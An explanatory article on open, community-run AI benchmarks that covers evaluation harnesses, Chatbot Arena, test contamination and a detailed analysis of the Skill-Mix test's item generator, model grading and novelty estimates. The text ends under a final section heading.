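# Open, community-run tests of AI capabilities: automatic item generation, model graders and contamination

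## How AI models are tested and what makes a test open

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text and writes text in reply to text. Companies sell these models as assistants for programming, research and office work, and buyers, scientists and governments want to know how capable each one is. The usual test is a benchmark, a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a fixed way of running and scoring them. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on one or more benchmarks.

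The companies that build the models also do much of the testing. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) wrote of benchmark results: "Evaluations are not just scorecards: they are advertisements." They pointed to models such as Google's PaLM and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0, which outsiders could not use, so the only scores were those the developers chose to publish. When a company does sell access, running a full set of benchmarks is expensive, and the cost is hardest on independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible. One proposed remedy is an open evaluation ecosystem, in which independent groups build the tests, run them and publish the results, so that no AI company controls the measurement of its own models.

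### From a prompt to a place on a leaderboard

ARC is a benchmark of school science questions. This invented example is typical: "A metal spoon stands in hot soup and its handle grows warm. Which process carries the heat up the spoon?" The options are conduction, convection, radiation and evaporation, and the answer key lists conduction as correct.

Many researchers run items like this with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. According to Biderman and colleagues, who develop it, the harness loads an item from a dataset and puts it into a template to make the prompt, the text that the model receives. It then sends the prompt to the model, gets back either text or a probability, and converts that into a score.

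With access to the probabilities, the tester does not need the model to write anything. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the harness can work out how likely the model makes each option as a continuation of the prompt. For a prompt x and an option y with tokens y₀, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, the sum is

log P(y | x) = log p(y₀ | x) + log p(y₁ | x, y₀) + … + log p(yₘ₋₁ | x, y₀, …, yₘ₋₂)

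and the option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. No term in the sum can be above zero, so long options tend to lose to short ones, and testers often divide the total by the option's length to correct for this.

Many companies that sell access to their models do not reveal these probabilities. Testers then have to let the model write its answer and use a short program to search the reply for a letter or a number. A model that replies "conduction, because metal passes heat along" may get no credit if the program looks only for the letter A.

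The harness compares each answer with the key, records a 1 or a 0, and averages over all the items to get the benchmark score. This score can depend heavily on the template. Biderman and colleagues ran several models on ARC with two common templates. One shows the question alone and compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. The other lists the options beside letters and compares the probabilities of the letters. On the harder part of ARC, Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the full texts and 72.4% with the letters, while Llama-2-7B scored 43.5% and 42.8%. Mistral's lead is either about 7 points or about 30, depending on the template, even though the items and key are the same. On the easier part of ARC, GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 72.4% with the full texts to 26.5% with the letters, about the score expected from guessing, because it failed to follow the lettered format.

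Chance also affects scores, especially on small benchmarks. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has 164 items. If a model's true success rate on such problems is 90%, sampling error alone can move its score by about 4.6 points in either direction (a 95% interval). That is more than the gap between many adjacent models on a leaderboard.

A leaderboard can at least use the same template for every model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, started its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 after one of its teams tried to reproduce the published scores of several models. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, this was nearly impossible because the releases came without code and mostly used prompts or settings that gave the model its best chance. The leaderboard tested every model on the same questions in the same order.

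### Why free-text answers need a grader

A program can grade a multiple-choice item by comparing the model's choice with the one of four options that the item's author marked as correct. Without options, a question such as "Why does the handle grow warm?" has countless correct answers. "Heat conducts through the metal" and "Fast-moving atoms at the hot end jostle their neighbours, and so on upwards" have almost no words in common, and a grader has to recognise that both are right. The best automatic tools for this are language models, which are also what is being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem.

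Some free-form answers avoid this problem because a tester can run a model's code against a set of checks, or compare the final number of a calculation with the known result. Older automatic measures count the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer, and they would fail on the two sentences about the spoon. Expert human markers do better, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes on complicated judgments. The remaining option is a model grader, a language model that marks another model's answers (often called "LLM-as-a-judge" in the literature). It usually works from a rubric, a list of separate criteria by which an answer earns points. Careful testers add a spot-check, in which people re-mark a sample of the grader's work. Skill-Mix, a 2023 proposal for tests built from random combinations of skills, depends on a model grader.

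Test items have also become much larger than a single question. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes benchmarks in which one item is a whole software project in a sealed environment. The model works through it in tens or hundreds of steps, and grading may require a second environment and a model grader.

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in April 2023, gives the grading to the public. A visitor to the website types any prompt and sees two answers side by side, without the names of the models. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. There is no answer key. To get from votes to a ranking, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, gave each model m a strength ξₘ and assumed that m beats a rival n with probability

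P(m beats n) = 1 / (1 + exp(ξₙ − ξₘ)).

They then chose the strengths that best fit all the votes. The site shows these on a scale like chess ratings, where small gaps mean very little. In the week to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking with 1527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1488, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. On the standard chess scale, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time, ties aside. IT之家 also warned that the ranking reflects users' preferences and is not a test of absolute ability.

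### Four meanings of "open"

People call a test open for at least four reasons: anyone may read its items, read and run its code, see its results, or take part by contributing to it or testing a model on it. In practice, a test can be open in some of these ways but not others, as four community projects show.

BIG-bench is a large public collection of test items from 2022, with several hundred authors. A BIG-bench score also depends on the code that runs the items. Some tasks mix multiple-choice and free-form examples, and these tasks crashed EleutherAI's harness until a May 2026 release left out the free-form examples (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*). Two testers can therefore both report results on BIG-bench's multiple-choice tasks but have run different sets of items. In 2026 BIG-bench is used mainly as part of other test suites.

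The harness's code is public and anyone can contribute new benchmarks, but users don't have to publish their results. A company can run thirty benchmarks in private and announce only the five that make its model look good, a practice that Biderman and colleagues say commercial pressure encourages. The project is active. Its May 2026 release added five benchmarks, including a set of a thousand Japanese questions on financial figures, and listed more than twenty first-time contributors.

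The Open LLM Leaderboard is the best example of public results. According to Latent Space's *benchmarks 201*, it ran on EleutherAI's harness. It published each model's inputs and outputs along with the scores, so readers could check what a model had written. But Hugging Face's staff chose the benchmarks, and the company's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* describes the selection as an attempt to cover reasoning and general knowledge across many fields. For many developers of freely downloadable models, that selection came to define what a good model was. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists the leaderboard as archived, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

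Chatbot Arena went furthest in letting the public take part. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on prompts of their own. Its founders committed to releasing data and code, but the dataset they announced held a little over 100,000 votes, less than half of the total. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the platform decides which two models appear and changes each model's chance of being chosen as models come and go. The project is now a company named Arena. It still ranks models by blind public votes, and it raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The project began as an outside check on AI labs but now does business with them. It has sold evaluations since September 2025, and the company, then called LMArena, named AI labs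 among the intended customers.

### How a test leaks

A score is informative only if the model has not already been exposed to the test. Contamination means that test items, their answers or close copies have reached a model before or during the test. It comes in degrees, which the spoon question can illustrate.

| What reaches the model | Example |
|---|---|
| The item, word for word | A file with the spoon question, its options and the key ends up in the training text. |
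| A paraphrase or translation | The training text asks, in French, why a steel ladle warms up in a pot of stew. |
| A discussion of the solution | A teacher's blog explains why "conduction" is right and why pupils fall for "convection". |
| Material made to resemble the test (cramming) | A developer trains the model on ten thousand new four-option questions about heat. |
| An answer found during the test | The model searches the web halfway through and finds the key. |

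Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans*, count paraphrases, translations and "derivative discussions" of test items as contamination, as well as the items themselves. They include these because developers commonly clean their training text by deleting passages that share long runs of words with a known test, which removes direct copies but leaves translated items and blog posts discussing them.

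Cramming is harder to classify. It is not strictly contamination, because no item has leaked, just as a pupil who works through practice papers is not cheating. But a benchmark only samples a wider ability, and a model drilled on one format may do much better on the sample than on the rest. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers tuned their models to the exact format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, down to the characters separating the parts of a prompt. Such training may raise a model's score without teaching it any science.

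Keeping a test's answers out of the training text does not stop a model from looking them up during the test. A tester can cut off web access, but a benchmark meant to measure research or office work would then leave out part of that work.

### To publish the items or to hide them

Most of the difficulties of open testing come from the trade-off between publishing a test's items and hiding them. If the makers publish the items, outsiders can check them, but developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident. Hiding the items keeps them out of training data for longer, but the public then has to trust whoever holds the test.

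Publishing a test's items and code lets outsiders find mundane errors, a benefit that is easy to underrate. The May 2026 harness release fixed the template for RACE, a reading test, which had been keeping a blank marker and dropping the body of the question. It also fixed a step that corrupted answers containing brackets in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. First-time contributors sent in these fixes, and they could find the faults because they could read both the items and the code. In a secret test, the same faults might have gone on distorting scores for years.

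There is also a good argument for keeping test items secret. Once an item is on the public web, developers can copy it into their training sets, and nobody can reliably remove it from all of them. In November 2026, Rogge ran six openly available models on Google's Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, which he describes as a private benchmark, though its leaderboard and his code for running it are public. A reader of the leaderboard can see which model came first but cannot check whether the questions are sound. Google also sells its own models, and while nothing suggests that it has misused its position, the reader has no way of finding out.

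Chatbot Arena avoids part of the dilemma by having no fixed items. Visitors write new prompts every day, so there is no answer key to leak. However, nobody can give next year's model the same test under the same conditions, and models are scored on voters' preferences instead of correctness. Other tests encrypt their items or put marker strings in them. Another option is an item generator, a procedure that makes new items on demand from lists, templates or code. Its makers can publish the procedure for everyone to inspect and wait until the day of the test to generate the questions.

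## Skill-Mix: a proposal for tests built from random combinations of skills

Skill-Mix is a test that generates its items instead of using a fixed set of questions. Each item names a few language skills, such as metaphor, and an unrelated topic, such as sewing. The model has to write a very short text about the topic that shows all the skills. A program picks the skills and the topic at random, so even the makers of the test do not know the next item.

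Six researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind proposed Skill-Mix in October 2023 because they thought existing benchmarks were becoming less useful. In *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) noted that leading models already scored above 90% on many of them. Most test questions came from human exams or textbooks, and developers were also training their models on textbooks and course materials. It had also become easy to train a model for a particular benchmark, since a strong model could turn a few of its questions into a large set of similar ones. Because companies keep their training text secret, outsiders could not tell whether a good answer was original or copied.

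### Seven requirements

Yu and colleagues wanted a test with seven properties:

1. It is clearly relevant to general intelligence and the understanding of language.
2. People can design and run it easily, even on a university budget.
3. It resists contamination and cramming.
4. It can show whether a model produces something that it did not see in training.
5. It is easy to grade in large numbers, and people can spot-check the grades.
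6. Its makers can easily make it harder as models improve.
7. The general public can understand it at some level, including why it resists contamination and how it shows novelty.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade but don't show whether a model can produce anything original, while free-text answers can show this but need a skilled marker. Skill-Mix addresses this problem by asking a model to combine familiar skills chosen at random. The test is easy to explain because each skill is ordinary, but the model has probably never seen that particular set of four or five skills applied to a topic such as beekeeping. Adding another skill makes the test harder.

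Skill-Mix draws on a theory that two of the six researchers, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, had published earlier that year. They assumed that understanding a short piece of text means applying several skills from a long list. Under some further assumptions, they showed that larger models get better at combining skills, including in combinations that never came up in training. A model ten times larger can combine roughly twice as many. If the theory is right, the number of skills a model can combine at once is a measure of its general ability. The case for the test depends heavily on this theory, since few users will ever need a red herring and a syllogism in the same sentence. Yu and colleagues describe Skill-Mix as a test of one particular sort of generalisation and say that no single test is definitive.

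### Choosing the skills and topics

The researchers took skills from textbooks on logic, rhetoric and theory of mind (how people reason about what others think and feel), and took literary devices from Wikipedia. They kept the 101 skills that had a definition an average college student could follow and a Wikipedia entry or listing. The Wikipedia requirement was meant to ensure that every model's training data covered the skills.

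The researchers dropped skills that were too common to be useful. One was pied piping, which means moving a whole phrase along with a question word, as in "Which house did she buy?" Models do this so often that they would earn points by accident. The researchers also dropped situational irony, such as a fire station burning down, because it combines badly with other skills, and they dropped skills that even a person would struggle to recognise in a text. These choices were sensible for a test that someone has to grade, but they bias the list towards skills that are easy to spot in two or three sentences.

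Skill-Mix uses 100 topics, selected from a long list gathered from places such as Reddit forums. Each topic's name makes up about one word in a million in Google's counts of words in books. At that frequency, any model's training data will include something about the topic, but is unlikely to include text about it that uses several of the chosen skills at once.

To prevent cramming, they published only ten skills and ten topics, picked at random. The rest formed a held-back list. The ten public skills give a fair idea of the range:

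| Skill | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Metaphor | Speaking of one thing by naming another |
| Red herring | An irrelevant point that distracts from the question |
| Modus ponens | If P then Q; P; therefore Q |
| Statistical syllogism | Reasoning from what holds for most cases to a single case |
| Accident (a fallacy) | Applying a rule of thumb to an exception, as in calling surgeons criminals because they cut people |
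| Complex question | A question with an assumption built into it |
| Self-serving bias | Taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances |
| Spatial reasoning | Working out how objects fit or lie in relation to each other |
| Emotional self-regulation | Managing one's own feelings or behaviour |
| Folk physics | Everyday knowledge of how objects behave |

The public topics are sewing, dueling, the Ottoman Empire, triathlons, beekeeping, survivalism, guerrilla warfare, gardening, knots and urbanism. With the full lists, the generator can combine five skills and a topic into about 7.9 billion different items. Yu and colleagues estimated that more than a third of GPT-4's correct answers to five-skill items used combinations that did not appear in the training text.

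### One item, from the draw to the score

For each item, the program draws k skills and one topic. The tester gives the model a definition and an example of each skill and asks for a natural text of up to a few lines. The tester then asks the model to improve its answer and limits it to k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence has to show more than one skill. The revised answer goes to the grader.

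The researchers tried many versions of this wording. In an early version the length limit applied from the start, and models sometimes dropped skills when they shortened their answers. The eighth version moved the limit to the second message, which helped a great deal. A later version raised the scores of GPT-4 and of Xwin-LM-70B, a free model built on Meta's LLaMA-2, but made the LLaMA-2 models slightly worse above k = 2, so the researchers kept the older wording for LLaMA-2 in those cases. This gave each model a fair chance to show its ability, but the models did not all answer the same prompt. Using the same prompt for every model was the Open LLM Leaderboard's main safeguard.

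The model grader, which may be a second copy of the model being tested, awards up to k + 3 points: one for each of the k skills, and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the sentence limit.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the rubric with an item about sewing that calls for modus ponens, a red herring and a metaphor in at most two sentences. The answer, modelled on real GPT-4 output, likens needles to keys for crafting melodies and stitches to notes in a symphony. It then wanders off to ask whether the early bird's song sounds like Mozart. The grader gave these points:

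| Criterion | Points | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 0 | There is an "if … then", but the text never states that the condition holds and draws no conclusion. |
| Red herring | 1 | The birdsong has nothing to do with sewing. |
| Metaphor | 1 | Stitches are notes. |
| On topic | 0.5 | Half of the text is about music and birds. |
| Makes sense | 1 | It is readable, if whimsical. |
| At most two sentences | 1 | It is one long sentence. |

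That makes 4.5 points out of 6. A line such as "If a needle is blunt, it snags the cloth; this one is blunt, so it will snag" would have earned the missing skill point.

A harder item required three sentences about dueling that showed self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and folk physics. GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duelist, who calls the fight a "dance with steel" (metaphor) and says his victory is as certain as an object's fall to the ground (folk physics). He reasons that he must be nimble because most duelists of his reputation are (statistical syllogism), and claims that only an uneven battlefield could defeat him (self-serving bias). The answer shows all four skills, but the one-word question "Defeat?" brings it to four sentences, so it earns 6 out of 7 points under the rubric. GPT-4 corrected the length when asked to recheck.

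The graders were bad at adding up points. In one example based on a real case, LLaMA-2 awarded four points but gave a total of three. The researchers used a short program to add the points and correct the point for length where necessary. Without definitions in the prompt, graders confused technical terms with everyday ones and accepted any complicated question as a "complex question". The prompt describes the writer as a student because graders showed some deference when it mentioned a professor.

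To reduce the effect of luck, each model answers every combination three times, and the grader marks each answer three times. A majority vote settles each criterion. The main measure is the full-mark rate, which counts only the best of the three answers:

full-mark rate = (1/M) · Σᵢ max(fᵢ₁, fᵢ₂, fᵢ₃)

Here M is the number of combinations (usually 100 when GPT-4 is the grader), and fᵢⱼ is 1 if answer j to combination i earned all k + 3 points and 0 otherwise.

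Two other measures are more lenient than the full-mark rate. Under the first, an answer passes if it shows all the skills and misses at most one of the other three points. Under the second, an answer's score is the fraction of skills it shows, but only if it earns all three other points. The dueling answer shows every skill but misses one of the other points, so it fails on the full-mark rate, passes on the first of these measures and scores zero on the second.

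Counting the best of three answers raises every model's score. If all items are equally hard and a model has a chance p of full marks on each attempt, its chance of getting full marks at least once is 1 − (1 − p)³. A best-of-three rate of 36% then corresponds to about 14% per attempt. If some items are much easier than others, the rate per attempt may be higher, though never above 36%.

### What the models scored

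The researchers tested ten models. These are the full-mark rates of seven of them, as graded by GPT-4. A dash marks a level they did not run.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .94 | .68 | .52 | .36 | .29 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | .53 | .20 | .08 | .04 | – |
| Xwin-LM-70B | .42 | .22 | .09 | .08 | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | .28 | .02 | .00 | – | – |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | .27 | .00 | .03 | – | – |
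| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | .22 | .05 | .02 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | .05 | .00 | .00 | – | – |

GPT-4 was far ahead of the other models. It did better with five skills than LLaMA-2-70B-Chat did with two, and most of the others could not handle three. The test is also hard for people. The researchers each tried six items at k = 4 and took more than seven minutes per item on average. Several models that ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on the Open LLM Leaderboard did worse than it on Skill-Mix, which Yu and colleagues took as a sign of cramming for the leaderboard.

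Scores fall from left to right partly because full marks require five points at k = 2 and eight at k = 5. If a model earned each point 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the best of its three answers counted, its full-mark rate would be about .93 at k = 2 and .82 at k = 5. GPT-4's rate was almost the same at k = 2 but fell to .36 at k = 5, so the additional points cannot explain most of the drop. Fitting more skills into so little text does seem to be harder.

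The all-or-nothing rule also makes the gaps between models look wider. At k = 3, GPT-4 scored .68 and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scored .02 under this rule, but their best answers averaged 5.7 and 4.4 points out of 6, a clear but less dramatic difference. Small differences in the table mean little, because with 100 combinations, sampling error alone can move GPT-4's rate at k = 5 by about nine percentage points in either direction.

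GPT-4 was also grading its own answers. When LLaMA-2-70B-Chat graded instead, it gave higher marks overall and favoured models from its own family, but GPT-4 still ranked first or tied for first at every k.

### The same answers under stricter rules

Some models earned points for skills they named in the text but didn't demonstrate. When asked to show five skills in a text about dueling, Xwin wrote of a swordsman "employing folk physics and metaphorical wit". Because people rarely name a skill while using it, Yu and colleagues rescored the answers and gave no point for any skill whose name appeared in the text.

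They then removed the commonest skills. Arora and Goyal's theory implies that models improve fastest on skills that turn up often in their training text, so rarer skills should make a harder test. The researchers took random passages of three sentences from RedPajama, a public collection of the kind of text used to train LLaMA, and had GPT-4 judge whether a given skill appeared in them. Seventeen skills occurred at least 5% of the time. They left out every combination containing one of these and kept the rule against naming skills. GPT-4's full-mark rates changed as follows:

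| Scoring rule | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | .94 | .68 | .52 | .36 | .29 |
| No points for a named skill | .91 | .63 | .45 | .24 | .19 |
| Common skills removed as well | .95 | .66 | .48 | .12 | .08 |

Rescoring the same answers under the rule against naming skills removed a third of GPT-4's successes at k = 5. Other models lost a larger share. At k = 3, the rule halved the success rates of GPT-3.5-turbo (from .20 to .10) and Xwin (from .22 to .11). In the original results, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat had unexpectedly scored higher at k = 3 than the much larger 70B version, but under the rule both scored .01.

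The evidence on common skills is weaker. Removing them made no real difference to GPT-4's success rates up to k = 4, where they rose slightly, and halved them only at k = 5 and above. The sample behind that drop is also small. Only about 39% of random five-skill combinations avoid all seventeen common skills, so about 39 of 100 would remain, and a rate of 12% would mean around five successes. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 26%.

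GPT-4 ranked first under all three sets of rules, so the broad comparison between models is robust. However, its success rate at combining five skills was about one in three or one in eight, depending on two reasonable decisions about scoring. Two groups that each ran "Skill-Mix at k = 5" with their own rubrics therefore could not compare their numbers. Yu and colleagues recommend the strictest version.

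### The plan for an ecosystem

The researchers proposed that independent research groups each build their own version of Skill-Mix with very different lists, for example of skills in coding, science, economics, mathematics or law. Each group would publish about 10% of its skills and topics, chosen at random, so that everyone could see what the test covers and how it differs from others. It would keep the rest secret so that the test stays difficult. If people came to trust these groups, the groups' ongoing assessments of AI could inform policy discussions.

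Secrecy is necessary because a fairly small collection of random items would reveal the complete lists, and because training on good answers can raise a model's score. But it also prevents outsiders from checking nine-tenths of the material. Yu and colleagues say the plan depends on the groups being seen as trustworthy, and leave open who would choose, fund or audit them.

The 2024 conference version, *SKILL-MIX* by Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2024), also checks whether the public tenth of the skills and topics is a good guide to the whole. GPT-4 and the LLaMA-2 models took a test made only from the ten public skills and topics, and the researchers call the results very close to those on the full test. That is true of GPT-4 at k = 2 and k = 3, where it scored .87 and .70 on the public test against .94 and .68 on the full one. But it scored .35 against .52 at k = 4, and .13 against .36 at k =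 5. Much of the gap at k = 5 may be chance, because the published averages are consistent with a sample of just 15 combinations. Even so, an outside developer who tests a model on the public lists should not expect the same score on the secret ones.

### Can the strongest model grade itself?

As the items get harder, fewer models will be able to grade them. The strongest available model is the obvious choice of grader, but it is also taking the test. Yu and colleagues ask whether anyone should trust the grade it gives its own work, and relate this to an old debate in education about whether it is harder to do well in an exam or to grade it well.

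In mathematics and science, checking a solution usually takes less ability than finding one. This was less obvious in other subjects, but the researchers say educators now broadly accept that grading is easier there too. They conclude that the champion can probably grade itself, as long as it keeps no memory of past interactions. Their impression from experience is that GPT-4 was better at grading than at writing for any given k, but they say the question needs more study.

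Skill-Mix answers should be easier to grade than to write. At k = 5, a model has to satisfy eight conditions together in four sentences, while the grader can check them one at a time, with a definition of each skill in front of it. Adding a sixth skill may make the task too hard for the model writing the answer, but it gives the grader only one more condition to check.

However, an easy task can still produce biased results. A model that misunderstands modus ponens will write faulty examples and then accept them as correct, and asking it three times will not help if it makes the same mistake each time. Skill-Mix also reports family bias in both graders, though less in GPT-4 than in LLaMA-2. When five people graded a few answers, they disagreed so much that the correct grade was hard to determine. Skill-Mix recommends keeping human spot-checks and making the grader follow a rubric and give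 its reasons, which made its mistakes easier to catch.

### What came of the proposal

Yu and colleagues published their code with the ten public skills and topics, and announced a leaderboard for the full test. To be listed, a developer had to give the group access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and an OpenAI key to pay for the grading.

As of December 2026, the wider network of independent groups running their own versions of Skill-Mix from secret lists does not appear to have formed. There also appear to be no published scores on the original test for the leading models of 2025 or 2026.

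Researchers took up the idea of random combinations, mostly for other purposes. *ConceptMix* (2024), which cites Skill-Mix as a partial inspiration, applies the idea to image generators and reports that images needed a more complicated way of writing prompts and grading results. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) uses the method to produce training data. A strong model receives a random pair of skills and a type of request, then writes a matching question and answer. With 500 skills, there are about 125,000 possible pairs. The same kind of generator can therefore produce both the test and training data for it, which is a difficulty for a test meant to resist targeted training. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) trained models on successful Skill-Mix answers and tested them on skills left out of the training.

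Researchers were still using the original code in 2026 for small-scale laboratory work. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes a way of teaching a model separate skills and then combining them. It tested Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, a small free model, on two of the ten public skills, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, because the model was bad at both. Each of the 50 test items required both skills. This is a reasonable way to study a training method, but it was not meant to rank models.

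*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) introduced Skill²-Bench, the nearest thing to a successor to Skill-Mix. Arora is a co-author. The benchmark covers 558 skills in nine domains, including coding, science, mathematics and planning, so it has some of the breadth that the 2023 plan was meant to get from many groups. Each item is a chain of two to ten steps. For example, a model might have to work out a mathematical result and then use it to plan a schedule. The difficulty lies in switching between skills, whereas in Skill-Mix a model must use them all in one short text. Programs check the steps that have a definite answer, and a model grader marks the rest.

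On 300 of these tasks, Gemini-3.1-pro scored 74.8%, GPT-5.5 72.7% and Claude-opus-4.7 70.0%. These figures are not comparable with GPT-4's rates from 2023, because Skill²-Bench averages the scores of the individual steps and gives credit for partly correct work. Claude-opus-4.7 was also the model grader, so the self-grading problem remains, but only for the open-ended steps.

He and colleagues also used their generator to make training tasks. Training on these raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 34.4% to 68.4%, almost the same as Claude-opus-4.7's. The small model also improved on outside benchmarks, so it had learned more than the test's format, but few people would consider it Claude's equal in general use. The group plans to publish the complete list of 558 skills, whereas the 2023 proposal would have kept nine-tenths of the list secret.

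## What calculation shows about novelty, secrecy and reuse

Anyone can use pencil and paper to check the claims for Skill-Mix about how many items the generator can make, whether correct answers must be new, and how long the lists can stay secret.

An item at k = 4 combines 4 of the 101 skills with one of the 100 topics. The order of the skills makes no difference, so the number of items is

C(101, 4) × 100 = (101 × 100 × 99 × 98) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) × 100 ≈ 408 million.

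A fifth skill raises the number of possible items to 7.9 billion, and a sixth raises it to about 127 billion. A developer who trained a model on a million random items at k = 4 would cover about a quarter of one percent of the possible items at that level. Memorising the answers is therefore a poor strategy, unless ordinary writing already contains most of the combinations.

### Are the correct answers new?

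Yu and colleagues tried to rule out that possibility for GPT-4. Its training text is secret, so they used RedPajama as a stand-in and estimated three quantities:

- p_s, the average chance that a short passage shows a given skill: at most 0.0144
- p_t, the average chance that it is about a given topic: at most 0.0022
- L, the number of sentences in the whole collection: at most 50 billion

The frequencies come from the method that identified the common skills, in which GPT-4 judged three-sentence passages. The researchers used more than 2,000 samples for skills and more than 8,000 for topics, and took the majority of 25 judgments on each sample. Both frequencies are upper limits at 95% confidence, and p_s excludes the 17 common skills.

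If skills and topics occur independently, a passage shows k particular skills and one particular topic with probability p_s^k p_t. A passage can start at any of the L sentences, so the collection should contain about p_s^k p_t L passages for an average combination. Some skills are commoner than others, but for a fixed average the total is largest when all are equally common, so unevenness can't raise it. Several passages may also show the same combination. The share of combinations already in the text is therefore at most

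p_s^k p_t L.

Now let α be the model's full-mark rate, the share of combinations it gets right. In the worst case for the novelty claim, the model succeeds on every combination that the text contains. The share of its successes that are new is then at least 1 − p_s^k p_t L / α, which is more than a third whenever α is greater than 1.5 × p_s^k p_t L. These are the results for GPT-4 under the strictest scoring rules:

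| k | Largest share already in the text | 1.5 times that share | GPT-4's full-mark rate | Share of successes that are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 (no limit) | 7.1 | .48 | No conclusion |
| 5 | 0.068 | 0.10 | .12 | At least 43% |
| 6 | 0.00098 | 0.0015 | .08 | At least 99% |

At k = 4 the formula gives a number above 1, so the text could contain every combination several times over. At k = 5 GPT-4 barely passes. Its rate of .12 probably rests on about five successes, and with three it would have failed. A training text a fifth longer than RedPajama would also overturn the result, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how long GPT-4's was. At k = 6 GPT-4 would still pass even if the text were fifty times longer.

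The result at k = 5 also depends on leaving out the 17 common skills. If each of them appears in just 5% of passages, the average frequency over all 101 skills is about 0.020, and the largest share already in the text rises to about 0.39. That is above GPT-4's rate on the full list, with or without points for named skills.

Passage length is a further problem, because the researchers measured frequencies in three sentences, but an answer may have four sentences at k = 5 and five at k = 6. If the chance of finding each skill or topic grows in proportion to length, the limit rises to about 0.38 at k = 5, which is well above GPT-4's rate. At k = 6 it rises to 0.035, and GPT-4's rate is still above it, though no longer by a wide margin.

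### The assumption of independence

The calculation multiplies the frequencies of five or six skills, which assumes that the skills are independent. Yu and colleagues verified this only for pairs, because checking larger groups takes too much computing. But skills can be independent in pairs without being independent in larger groups. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of the events "first coin heads", "second coin heads" and "coins match" are independent, yet all three occur together a quarter of the time, twice as often as multiplication predicts.

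Skills also cluster in real writing for a more ordinary reason, which is that speeches and opinion columns contain more metaphors, fallacies and syllogisms than product listings do. Suppose a tenth of the text is richer than average in every skill, and the rest is just poor enough to keep the average the same. The next table gives the success rate that would then be needed to show that a third of GPT-4's successes are new.

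| Richest tenth of the text | Excess of pairs over independence | Rate needed at k = 5 | Rate needed at k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the rest | None | 0.10 | 0.0015 |
| Twice the average | 11% | 0.38 | 0.010 |
| Three times the average | 44% | 2.5 (impossible) | 0.11 |

The claim fails at k = 5 even with the milder clustering. With the stronger clustering it also fails at k = 6, though a check on pairs should have a fair chance of detecting a 44% excess. Yu and colleagues report only that they made the check, not how large an excess it could have detected.

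Other errors lead the formula to understate novelty. It counts a combination as seen even if the skills appear together by accident in a muddled passage that would never earn full marks, and it assumes that GPT-4 succeeded on every combination it had seen. On balance, GPT-4 probably produced new combinations at k = 6, but the evidence at k = 5 is too weak to support that claim.

### Does a new combination show understanding?

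Yu and colleagues present the result as evidence that GPT-4 is more than a "stochastic parrot". The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors introduced this phrase in 2021 for a system that strings words together by probability without understanding their meaning. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that experts need to agree on whether models have passed this stage, either by understanding the world or at least by producing something they never saw in training. Skill-Mix addresses only the second, weaker alternative. It defines going beyond a parrot as correctly using a combination of skills and topic that did not appear in the training text.

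Novelty alone is easy to achieve. A simple program could store one stock sentence for each skill, with a gap for the topic, and paste together combinations that nobody has written. Skill-Mix makes this harder by allowing only k − 1 sentences for k skills and by giving a point for making sense. A model that passes must have fitted the skills to the topic and to each other, which takes more than retrieval. But the grader decides whether the model has done this well, so the argument that the model understands can be no stronger than the grading.

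*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) raises a broader objection. It compares general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street story that is supposed to hold everything in the world. The rooms contain odd and arbitrary collections, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, but argue that any benchmark is specific and finite and so cannot represent something as vague as "language understanding". This applies to Skill-Mix despite its billions of items, because they are all requests for a few sentences that display textbook devices. Adding more of them doesn't test whether a model can follow a long argument or notice that a customer is upset.

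### Why a huge number of items does not protect the lists

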